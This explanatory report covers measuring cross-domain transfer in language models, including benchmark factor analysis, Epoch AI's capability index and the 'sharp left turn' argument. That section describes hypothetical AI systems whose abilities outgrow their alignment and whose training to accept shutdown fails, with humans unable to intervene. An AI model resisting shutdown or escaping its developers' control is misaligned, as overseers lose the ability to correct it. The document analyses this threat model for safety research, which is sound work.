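# Measuring cross-domain transfer of capability gains in language models

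## The sharp left turn, and three things a rise in scores can mean

Cross-domain transfer is the effect that training a language model on one kind of task has on its performance at another kind. For example, training on competition mathematics may make a model better or worse at programming, or make no difference. The size of this effect matters for judging what a new model can do beyond the tests its developer chose. It also matters to the "sharp left turn", a well-known argument about the dangers of advanced AI. In this argument, a system's abilities at some point spread to many fields nobody trained it for, but the training that kept it safe does not spread with them.

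Published scores rarely show how much transfer has taken place, because different changes in a model can produce the same scores. Suppose a developer's old model solved 40% of the problems on each of three tests, in mathematics, programming and planning (putting steps in a workable order), and the new release solves 60% on each. The model may have gained one ability, such as checking its own work, that helps in all three domains. The developer may instead have assembled a separate set of training problems for each test, and each set may have raised the score only on its own test. Or the old model could already solve most of these problems occasionally, and the new training made the right answers more frequent.

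The figures are invented, but the situation is common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from what developers do after a model's initial training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data. Developers can most easily target a particular kind of task in the later stages.

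### Training and testing terms

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, shows a base model treating an instruction as text to complete. In transfer experiments, "base model" more loosely means the model just before the training under study, even if it has already been through other training.

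Post-training is all training after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Each training step raises the probability that the model assigns to the example. The examples may come from human writers or from a stronger model, so SFT can give the model a lot of new information or hardly any.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers rather than imitating examples, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. Take the problem "A bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The model writes out its working and ends with a number. The program extracts the last number, compares it with 46, and awards 10 points if they match and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators that named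 the method, used this rule for grade-school word problems. The program doesn't check the working, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation. The training objective also subtracts a penalty as the model drifts from its starting point.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A domain is a broader family of tasks that share subject matter and answer format. In competition mathematics, for example, the answer is usually a number or an expression, while in code generation it is a program that must pass certain tests. The boundaries between domains are a matter of judgement. Grade-school word problems and competition problems could count as one domain or two, and the choice affects how impressive a given case of transfer looks. When researchers train a model in one domain and test it in another, the first is the source domain and the second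 is the target domain. Transfer is the change in target-domain performance caused by the source-domain training, and it can be negative.

### General gain, bundled narrow gains and elicitation

A thought experiment can distinguish most of the possible histories of the new release. We start from the old model and repeat the post-training exactly, with the same mathematics and planning data, but leave out everything to do with programming. Then we run the programming test.

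If the score still rises from 40% to about 60%, the programming data was largely unnecessary and the release contained a general gain, which is an improvement with one cause that raises performance in many domains, including domains absent from the training. If the score stays at 40% while mathematics and planning rise as before, the release contained bundled narrow gains, which are separate improvements, each with its own training data, that happened to arrive in the same model. Real cases will often fall in between. A score of 48%, for example, would suggest that two fifths of the programming gain came from something other than the programming data.

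The final training stage of *Tulu 3* comes close to a real example of bundling. It combined about 30,000 prompts from three sets, each with its own checker: the word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can verify. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores on the matching benchmarks rose from 84.3 to 87.6 for the word problems, from 42.0 to 43.7 for competition mathematics, and from 81.1 to 82.4 for constrained instructions. The score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with no counterpart in that stage's training data, stayed at 83.9, and the score on a broad knowledge test fell by half a point. The average across the suite rose from 64.4 to 64.8, and someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model had become slightly better in general.

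The fit is loose, though, because the gains are small and a chat benchmark outside the three sets rose by a full point. The team also chose which saved version of the model to release by its scores on competition mathematics and constrained instructions, which biases those two scores upward. And because the final run mixed all three sets, we can't tell from its scores whether the word problems helped with the competition problems. Testing that would require a run without the word problems.

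The imagined experiment is not enough to identify elicitation, which depends on what the old model could do before any of this training began. Elicitation makes an existing ability appear more reliably, while acquisition adds one the model lacked. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish the two by a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training that shifts probability within this set is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation, their word for acquisition. "Practically" matters because a language model gives some tiny probability to a vast number of possible texts, including correct proofs of hard theorems, so hardly anything would count as new if any nonzero probability were enough.

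A short calculation shows how large a gain elicitation can produce. When training rewards good answers and penalizes drift from the starting model, the ideal result has the form

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where *p*₀(*y*) is the probability the starting model gave to answer *y*, *R*(*y*) is the reward for that answer and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies probabilities that were already there. Suppose the old model solves a certain problem once in a hundred tries, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and *β* is 0.2. The odds of a right answer start at 1 to 99. Training multiplies them by *e*⁵, about 148, which makes them 148 to 99, and the model now solves the problem about 60% of the time. Nothing in the arithmetic required a new ability. If the old model would have needed a trillion tries, on the other hand, its answers during training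 would all fail the check, every reward would be zero, and there would be nothing to amplify.

Li and Liu reject the idea that SFT brings out old abilities while reinforcement learning discovers new ones. Imitating a stronger model's solutions can teach a model things it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning under a tight penalty may do no more than the reweighting just described. They acknowledge that their own criterion is imprecise, because what counts as accessible depends on the budget. If an answer turns up once in a thousand tries, a user who asks once probably won't see it, but a laboratory that samples ten thousand times probably will.

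Elicitation is therefore compatible with either of the other two explanations, which compete with each other. Whether a gain has one cause or several is a separate question from whether the abilities behind it are new. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contains a case that bears on both questions. Lambert holds what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, according to which the base model fixes the vast majority of a final model's potential and post-training draws it out. He also reports that base models given reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems learn to write out full chains of reasoning and then score higher on a whole suite of reasoning tests. One of the tests he names, AIME, is a mathematics competition, so a higher score on it shows no transfer between domains, but the others include logic puzzles and a mixed collection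 of reasoning tasks. If his theory is right, the gain is both broad and elicited, because the model could already reason in steps and training on mathematics made it do so by habit.

In the imagined experiment, then, elicitation does not imply any particular programming score. If training brought out a shared habit, programming improves without programming data. If it brought out programming skill specifically, leaving out the data leaves the score at 40%, but the missing points are easy to recover, perhaps with a better prompt or a handful of examples, because the model has little left to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that this matters for safety because a latent ability may need very little data and computation to surface, so people with few resources could bring it out, whereas a missing ability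 takes more of both to teach. The paper adds that a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical scores, so telling them apart takes tests beyond comparisons of ordinary performance.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, with a correction after every guess, and then tested them on other shapes. In all cases but one, people improved more on shapes like those they had practised on. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two share identical elements, such as the habit of adding a little because one's guesses tend to be too low. They also saw that checking whether people who are good at one task are good at the other is a weak substitute for training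 them, because such a correlation might reflect inborn capacities that go together, even if improving at one task doesn't improve the other.

Later researchers sorted cases of transfer by the distance between domains. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as the spread of a skill between closely related domains, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer as its spread between loosely related ones, such as algebra and Chinese. They pooled earlier meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games, covering 21,968 participants. They found near transfer, but the average benefit for far transfer was only 0.12 standard deviations in the raw results. It fell to zero once they counted only studies whose control group also did some activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

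Some researchers do not accept that far transfer has a single size to estimate. Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy, *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), has nine dimensions. Three describe what transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance, and the demands on memory. Six describe the distance between the settings, including the field of knowledge, the time elapsed and the social situation. On this view, a single number for far transfer averages effects that should be kept separate. In reply, Gobet and Sala looked for variation in far transfer between types of training and found none beyond chance. The wider dispute continues. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, find little agreement on when skills carry over, and attribute this partly to researchers using the word "context" for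 different things.

None of this predicts what a language model will do, because a few weeks of memory exercises are a very different intervention from a training run that adjusts billions of numerical weights. The vocabulary is still useful, and so is the idea of identical elements, which gives a reason not to judge distance by subject matter alone. A mathematics problem and a scheduling puzzle look far apart to a human reader. For a language model they may share the element that matters, a long written chain of steps, so transfer between them could be nearer than it looks. They may also share something trivial, such as the instruction to put the final answer on the last line.

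### The sharp left turn

The question of how far abilities spread became especially important in AI safety in 2022, when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute briefly described what he considered the hard part of the field in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected that AI systems would at some point begin to "work really well in domains really far beyond the environments of their training". He had in mind domains such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, which would let a system reshape the world if it mastered them. He also expected that the system's alignment, its disposition to do what its developers intend, would fail to extend along with its abilities. This scenario is the sharp left turn, and he summarized his position as "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

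Human evolution illustrates both parts of the argument. Humans built rockets and reached the moon with abilities that had evolved for other purposes. Natural selection favoured traits that helped pass on genes, including appetites for food and sex. When humans became able to understand genetic fitness, they kept these appetites but did not start pursuing fitness itself, and they invented contraception.

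Soares imagines a developer whose systems learn to pursue goals written in plain English, let certain characters switch them off in simulated games, and answer moral questions correctly. The systems seem to behave as intended until their abilities begin to generalize. Their training to stop believing comfortable falsehoods then carries over well, but their training to accept being switched off fails. Soares attributes this difference to a common structure in accurate and useful thinking, which systems can learn from many different tasks. Once a system comes near that structure, further training and use bring it closer. The same structure can serve different goals, and in his account no comparable force pulls a system's goals towards those of its developers. The process does not require an AI that rewrites itself. Soares points out that humans outstripped the other animals without being able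 to do so.

Much of this argument is open to dispute, and readers raised objections under the post. One objected that AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, that any working alignment method will exploit a difference, and that the analogy therefore cannot show which methods will fail. The same reader granted that good scientific reasoning and the determined pursuit of goals may share a deep structure, but asked why they should arrive together. Matter and energy are also fundamentally the same thing, yet people learned to harness enormous amounts of energy long before they could make matter in any quantity. Another reader noted that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas an AI system might learn its picture of the world separately from its goals, which should make the goals somewhat easier to carry over.

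The idea is also hard to test. Soares holds that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, since he expects systems to do well on such measures before the turn. He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now may see little to change their minds until it is too late. Waiting for the turn is a poor way to study it, which is the main reason to try to produce something like it deliberately, on a small scale.

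Doing so requires a more exact statement of what the event consists of. A group of researchers at DeepMind, the AI laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, broke the idea into separate claims:

- **Claim 1.** Capabilities generalize far. Some AI system performs well, and it also performs well in new domains that its training did not optimize for, with no tuning specific to those domains.
- **Claim 1a (optional).** Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
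- **Claim 1b (optional).** They do so in a discrete transition, as opposed to a continuous improvement.
- **Claim 2.** Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition.

The optional claims make the scenario more dangerous, but its core does not depend on them. The researchers also listed a Claim 3, that humans cannot step in to prevent the transition or align the system during it. This claim is as much about institutions and reaction times as about models.

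Bundling narrow gains into one release can easily mimic the optional Claims 1a and 1b, but not the main Claim 1. In the new release with three higher scores, every domain improved at once, as in Claim 1a, and in one jump between versions, as in Claim 1b. But if the developer trained on each domain separately, Claim 1 is false of this release, and the scores rose together only because the gains were released together.

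An ability that training merely brought out, by contrast, can still satisfy Claim 1 if it appears in domains outside that training. In one of the mechanisms that the DeepMind researchers proposed for a rapid transition, the relevant abilities are already present in the trained model, and some input or situation reveals them. In another, the lack of a single skill holds back many others, which all become effective once the model gains it.

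### Why an analogue needs more than a narrow gain

A sharp left turn analogue is a smaller experiment meant to reproduce the essential features of the transition. Researchers take a model of modest ability and train it to behave well in some way, such as reporting its own mistakes honestly. They confirm that the behaviour holds across the tasks the model can do. They then increase its capabilities without further training in honesty, and test whether it is still honest on tasks it could not do before. They hope to learn which alignment techniques survive such a change, using models too weak to do damage.

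Suppose a model trains on a large set of mathematics problems and improves only at mathematics. If it remains honest, the result offers little reassurance, because apart from harder mathematics, the model gained no competence outside the domains its honesty training covered. If it becomes less honest, thousands of training steps on unrelated material may have weakened the effect of its honesty training. Developers have reason to care about this problem, but it differs from the one Soares described. Mixing some honesty examples into the mathematics training might be enough to fix it. In a sharp left turn, alignment fails because the system can now do things and consider options that its alignment training did not cover, and extra examples from the old domains would not obviously help.

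The scores in *Tulu 3* show how easily the two could be confused. During the stage that raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores, its average on six safety benchmarks fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model's average fell from 89.0 to 88.3. Programming and general reasoning scores hardly moved, so there was no broad gain in ability that the safety training could have failed to keep up with. A small loss of earlier training, or noise, would explain the drop. But a graph of only the mathematics and safety scores would look like a small sharp left turn, with capability rising and alignment falling.

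People can disagree about how strictly an analogue must satisfy each of the DeepMind researchers' claims, but experimenters need evidence for Claim 1 before they interpret the alignment results. They need to show that competence rose in domains left out of the capability training, and that it rose enough for the model to do things there that it previously could not.

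## The general capability factor and how it is fitted

Training experiments give the most direct evidence that competence has spread to new domains, but they are expensive, and outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's post-training. Researchers can instead use free, published scores from developers, academics and testing firms, which cover hundreds of language models and dozens of benchmarks. A single number per model, called the general factor, can reproduce much of the resulting table. Researchers calculate this factor in several ways, and the choice of method and benchmarks affects how general it looks.

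### From correlations to one factor

The scores form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The first step is to compute a correlation for every pair of columns. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when models that score above average on one benchmark also do so on the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, did this for benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, so a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

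Some of this agreement only reflects the passage of time. If two benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, the newer models will score higher than the older ones on both, whatever the benchmarks test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes the correlations among all the benchmarks at once. It usually begins by rescaling every benchmark to have a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

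For example, take three benchmarks in mathematics, programming and planning, and suppose that each pair has a correlation of 0.7. The total variance is 3. By symmetry the best weights are equal, and PCA sets them to 1/√3 so that their squares add up to 1. The variance of the first component is then

$$\frac{1}{3}\,(3 + 6 \times 0.7) = 2.4$$

which is 80% of the total. If the three benchmarks were unrelated, every weighted sum of this kind would have a variance of 1, or a third of the total.

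Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the correlations come from. With one factor, it treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a separate part:

$$z_{mb} = \lambda_b f_m + u_{mb}$$

Here *z* is the rescaled score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, *f* is the model's position on the factor, and *u* is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. The loading *λ* measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor and equals the correlation between them. Its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so in the example each loading must be √0.7, or about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variance. PCA gave 80% for the same data because its components also absorb some benchmark-specific variance, so percentages from the two methods are not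 directly comparable.

Neither calculation determines how many factors to keep. A table with ten benchmarks yields ten components, and one of them will be the largest even if the scores are pure noise. Parallel analysis generates many tables of random numbers with the same numbers of rows and columns, then keeps only the real components that are larger than their random counterparts. The largest random component is typically about 1.5 times the average size for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but about 3.5 times for 29 models and 27 benchmarks, so small studies have much more trouble separating a factor from chance.

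### How many factors the studies found

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 benchmarks from the HELM test suite. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using a procedure that balances fit against simplicity, and interpreted them as comprehension (tasks such as summarizing news articles), language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning (mathematics and abstract patterns). The factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively, so none of them dominated.

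The three abilities also responded differently to training. Models trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single general factor would have hidden this trade-off. The statistical fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models, but a Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups.

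Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The average correlation across 12 tests was 0.73, against roughly 0.45 to 0.50 for intelligence tests in people. They had expected four separate abilities beneath a general one, but that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a single factor fitted badly, scoring 0.81 on a measure where they required 0.95. The structure that fitted had a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

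The evidence for one strong factor has two weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac note that parallel analysis gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases. Nine of their 12 tests came from a single exam collection, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests among those nine correlated with each other at 0.98 or higher. Some of the general factor's strength may therefore come from measuring nearly the same thing several times, and the two acknowledge that their narrow range of tests may have inflated it.

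In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed a more varied set of 10 benchmarks, using scores for 156 models from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks included graduate-level science, programming, competition mathematics, following instructions, reading long documents and working in a computer terminal. Parallel analysis again indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had the highest loading (0.943), and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, had the lowest (0.768). Squaring these loadings shows that the factor accounts for 89% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores and 59% in Humanity's Last Exam scores. The average of the squared loadings over all ten benchmarks is the reported 75%.

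The choice of tests probably explains some of the change from three factors to one. Burnell and colleagues included raw text prediction, on which instruction-tuned models did worse, while the ten newer benchmarks all measure how well a model carries out a request. A factor also describes only the benchmarks it was fitted to. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles adapted from neuropsychology, and scores on a visual test of abstract patterns had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but the result is a reason to check whether a factor fitted mostly to text tasks also applies to visual puzzles.

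Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered a broader set of benchmarks, all created since 2023, including games, computer-aided design, video and the use of ordinary desktop software. The first principal component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so a model that scores higher on any of these benchmarks also scores higher on the component. The wider range of tasks is a more likely reason than the method for the figure being lower than 75%, because PCA tends to give higher percentages than factor analysis.

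### The Rosetta Stone formula

PCA and factor analysis both work most easily on a complete table, and tables of benchmark scores are mostly empty. Few people bother to run a new model on an old benchmark that it would nearly ace, or an old model on a new benchmark where it would score zero. For its PCA, Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided filling gaps by fitting a formula to the scores that exist. The paper, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

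$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point as capability changes. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can solve one can solve most of the others.

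The formula closely resembles those of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It can compare two models with no benchmark in common if the scores of other models link their benchmarks. Suppose that an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a new one, and a third model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new. If both slopes are 1, the third model's scores place the new benchmark 2 units above the old one in difficulty, because *σ*(2) is 88%. The new model is therefore 2 units more capable than the old model.

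The formula also explains why equal progress can look very uneven in published scores. Take a benchmark with a slope of 2, and let a model's capability rise by 0.55 units, which is about as much as the best models gained each year in the data that Ho and colleagues used. The number inside the sigmoid rises by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*^1.1, or about 3. The effect on the score depends on where it began:

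| Score before | Odds before | Odds after | Score after | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.14 | 0.41 | 29% | 17 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 75% | 25 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 22 | 96% | 8 |

The same rise in capability would produce a 25-point gain in programming and an 8-point gain in mathematics if the two benchmarks had the same slope and started at 50% and 88%, respectively. Someone who saw only the gains might think the training run was aimed at programming.

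To fit the formula, Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They then used a standard least-squares routine to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a mild penalty on large values, with a strength of 0.1, to keep the estimates from becoming extreme.

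The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Neither does halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of resolving ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

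Several checks suggest that these numbers don't depend heavily on the details. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the formula 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed little. They also compared the capabilities with a measure from outside the table, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%.

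Other limitations come from using whole-benchmark averages, whereas item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the answers would be the same. Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are also unreliable because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably exaggerates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

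### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same formula in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. The index began with about 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which is generated from the index's data, now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The original scale produces small, unfamiliar numbers, so Epoch AI rescales it to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

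The fitting method has changed since the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the main index now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of the single best estimate that least squares gave. Epoch AI publishes their average and an interval containing the middle 90%. The new fit also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so noisier benchmarks have less influence on the result. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes their values by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

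A benchmark with a steep slope separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, while one with a shallow slope can compare models across a much wider range. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. In its example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

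Before fitting its index, Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for known errors in the questions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a raw score of 25% becomes 0. About 43% of the problems in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath turned out to be faulty, so a model that got the other 57% right receives full marks. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest, so it may overstate the performance an ordinary user gets.

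Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so adding a benchmark can shift the values of models whose own scores haven't changed. Ho and colleagues used time horizons as an independent check on their scale, but time horizons are now among the index's 59 benchmarks, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it was in the paper.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fit about as well as the sigmoid, so the scores give little reason to prefer either version of "equal steps". The essay *General capability* raises the more basic problem that equal steps in benchmark scores may not be equal steps in the skill the benchmark stands for, such as software engineering, which is usually what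 readers care about.

### Residuals and "Claudiness"

A residual is the part of a score that the general factor doesn't predict. If the formula predicts that a model will score 50% on a benchmark and it scores 60%, the residual is 10 points. Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but some of it is related to which developer made the model.

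The clearest cases in the paper are SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, and GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted from its general capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted from its own. On GeoBench, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text and images.

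Residuals tend to understate specialization, because a specialized score also raises the estimate of general capability. Suppose a model has scores on four equally informative benchmarks, all near the middle of the curve, and extra training raises one score by 12 points without affecting the others. The fit raises all four predicted scores by about 3 points, which leaves a residual of +9 on the benchmark that improved and −3 on each of the other three. The model would appear slightly more capable in general, with a strength in one area and mild weaknesses elsewhere, although only one score changed. If the developer had trained on all four benchmarks separately, every residual would be close to zero.

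Ho and colleagues looked for targeted training by comparing two groups of benchmarks created since 2024. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one major developer had publicly reported a score on it, and fitted capabilities separately to the optimized-for benchmarks and the rest. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the usual rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference could be due to chance. The test is also imprecise because developers can report scores on benchmarks they didn't train for, or train for a type of task without reporting any score on it.

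Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is a present-day version of this comparison. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but recalculates each model's capability using only one domain's benchmarks. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. The method can reveal an unusually strong model or a sudden jump within a domain, but not whether mathematics is improving faster than programming over the long run, because Epoch AI scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

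When residuals on several benchmarks are correlated, they form a second factor. In Epoch AI's PCA, the second component gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model works as an agent, such as doing office tasks (0.42), operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and building factories in the game Factorio (0.33). It gave negative weights to benchmarks that test understanding video (−0.35) and judging physical scenes from images (−0.28), and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic work, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general capability.

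The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". In the parallel analysis, the component's size was on the borderline of what random data would produce, and some of the underlying scores were estimates for missing results. The sorting by developer is better evidence that the component is real than its size is, because the PCA did not use information about who made each model. The sorting also fits Anthropic's aim at the time of building models that were especially good at agentic coding.

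## Why a strong general factor does not prove a general ability

When a new model improves on dozens of benchmarks at once, the general factor suggests a simple explanation: one ability determines most scores, and the new model has more of it. Written out in full, this inference has five premises:

1. Across models, scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly.
2. One factor accounts for most of these correlations.
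3. The factor measures a single ability that causes the scores.
4. The ability that distinguishes one model from another is also what grows when training improves a single model.
5. When a model's scores rise together, the model has gained more of that ability.

If all five claims are true, a broad rise in scores is a general gain. Factor studies support the first two well, though they give different estimates of how much the factor explains. The other three are about causes and changes, and a table of scores from different models contains no direct evidence about either.

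### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a strong general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Developers pay for progress on all of them because customers want models that can do many things, so scores rise together.

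AI has resembled each of these worlds at different times. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, yet they overtook specialized systems on many language tasks.

A short calculation shows how closely the contingent world can imitate the deep one. Take ten skills with no causal link between them, and write model *m*'s level of skill *i* as

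$$s_{mi} = \sqrt{0.75}\,E_m + \sqrt{0.25}\,u_{mi}$$

*E* is the developer's overall effort, such as money, computing power and staff time, and *u* is everything specific to that skill in that model. These quantities are independent and have a variance of 1, so each skill also has a variance of 1 and any two skills have a correlation of 0.75. Effort affects all ten skills only because developers with bigger budgets buy more training data for each of them. The variance of the first principal component is

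$$\frac{1}{10}\,(10 + 90 \times 0.75) = 7.75$$

which is 77.5% of the total variance of 10. Each of the other nine components accounts for just 2.5%.

If *E* stands for a single underlying ability instead of effort, the equation and every number calculated from it stay the same. Factor analysis would find one factor with 75% of the variance in both cases. Haznitrama and colleagues found the same percentage for ten real benchmarks and took it as strong evidence for a general capability, but ten skills with ten separate training budgets could also have produced it.

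Epoch AI sees some signs of the contingent world. The second component in its data, "Claudiness", suggests that Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be odd if any good training improved everything. Neither sign is conclusive, since developers might buy specialized data and still get a lot of transfer from it. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question.

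### Thomson's sampling argument and mutualism

The same dispute arose earlier over human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson objected that the correlations could arise without it. In his alternative, the sampling model, every test draws on many basic processes. Any two tests share some of these processes, so their scores correlate even if the processes themselves are unrelated.

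Suppose each test uses a random 75 of 100 independent processes, all with equal weight. Two tests will share about 56 processes on average, so the correlation between them will be the shared fraction, 56/75, or about 0.75. The first component of ten such tests would explain about 77.5% of the variance, the same as before. Edward Thorndike, who ran the rectangle experiments on transfer, later proposed a similar theory, which fits his view that practice carries over through identical elements.

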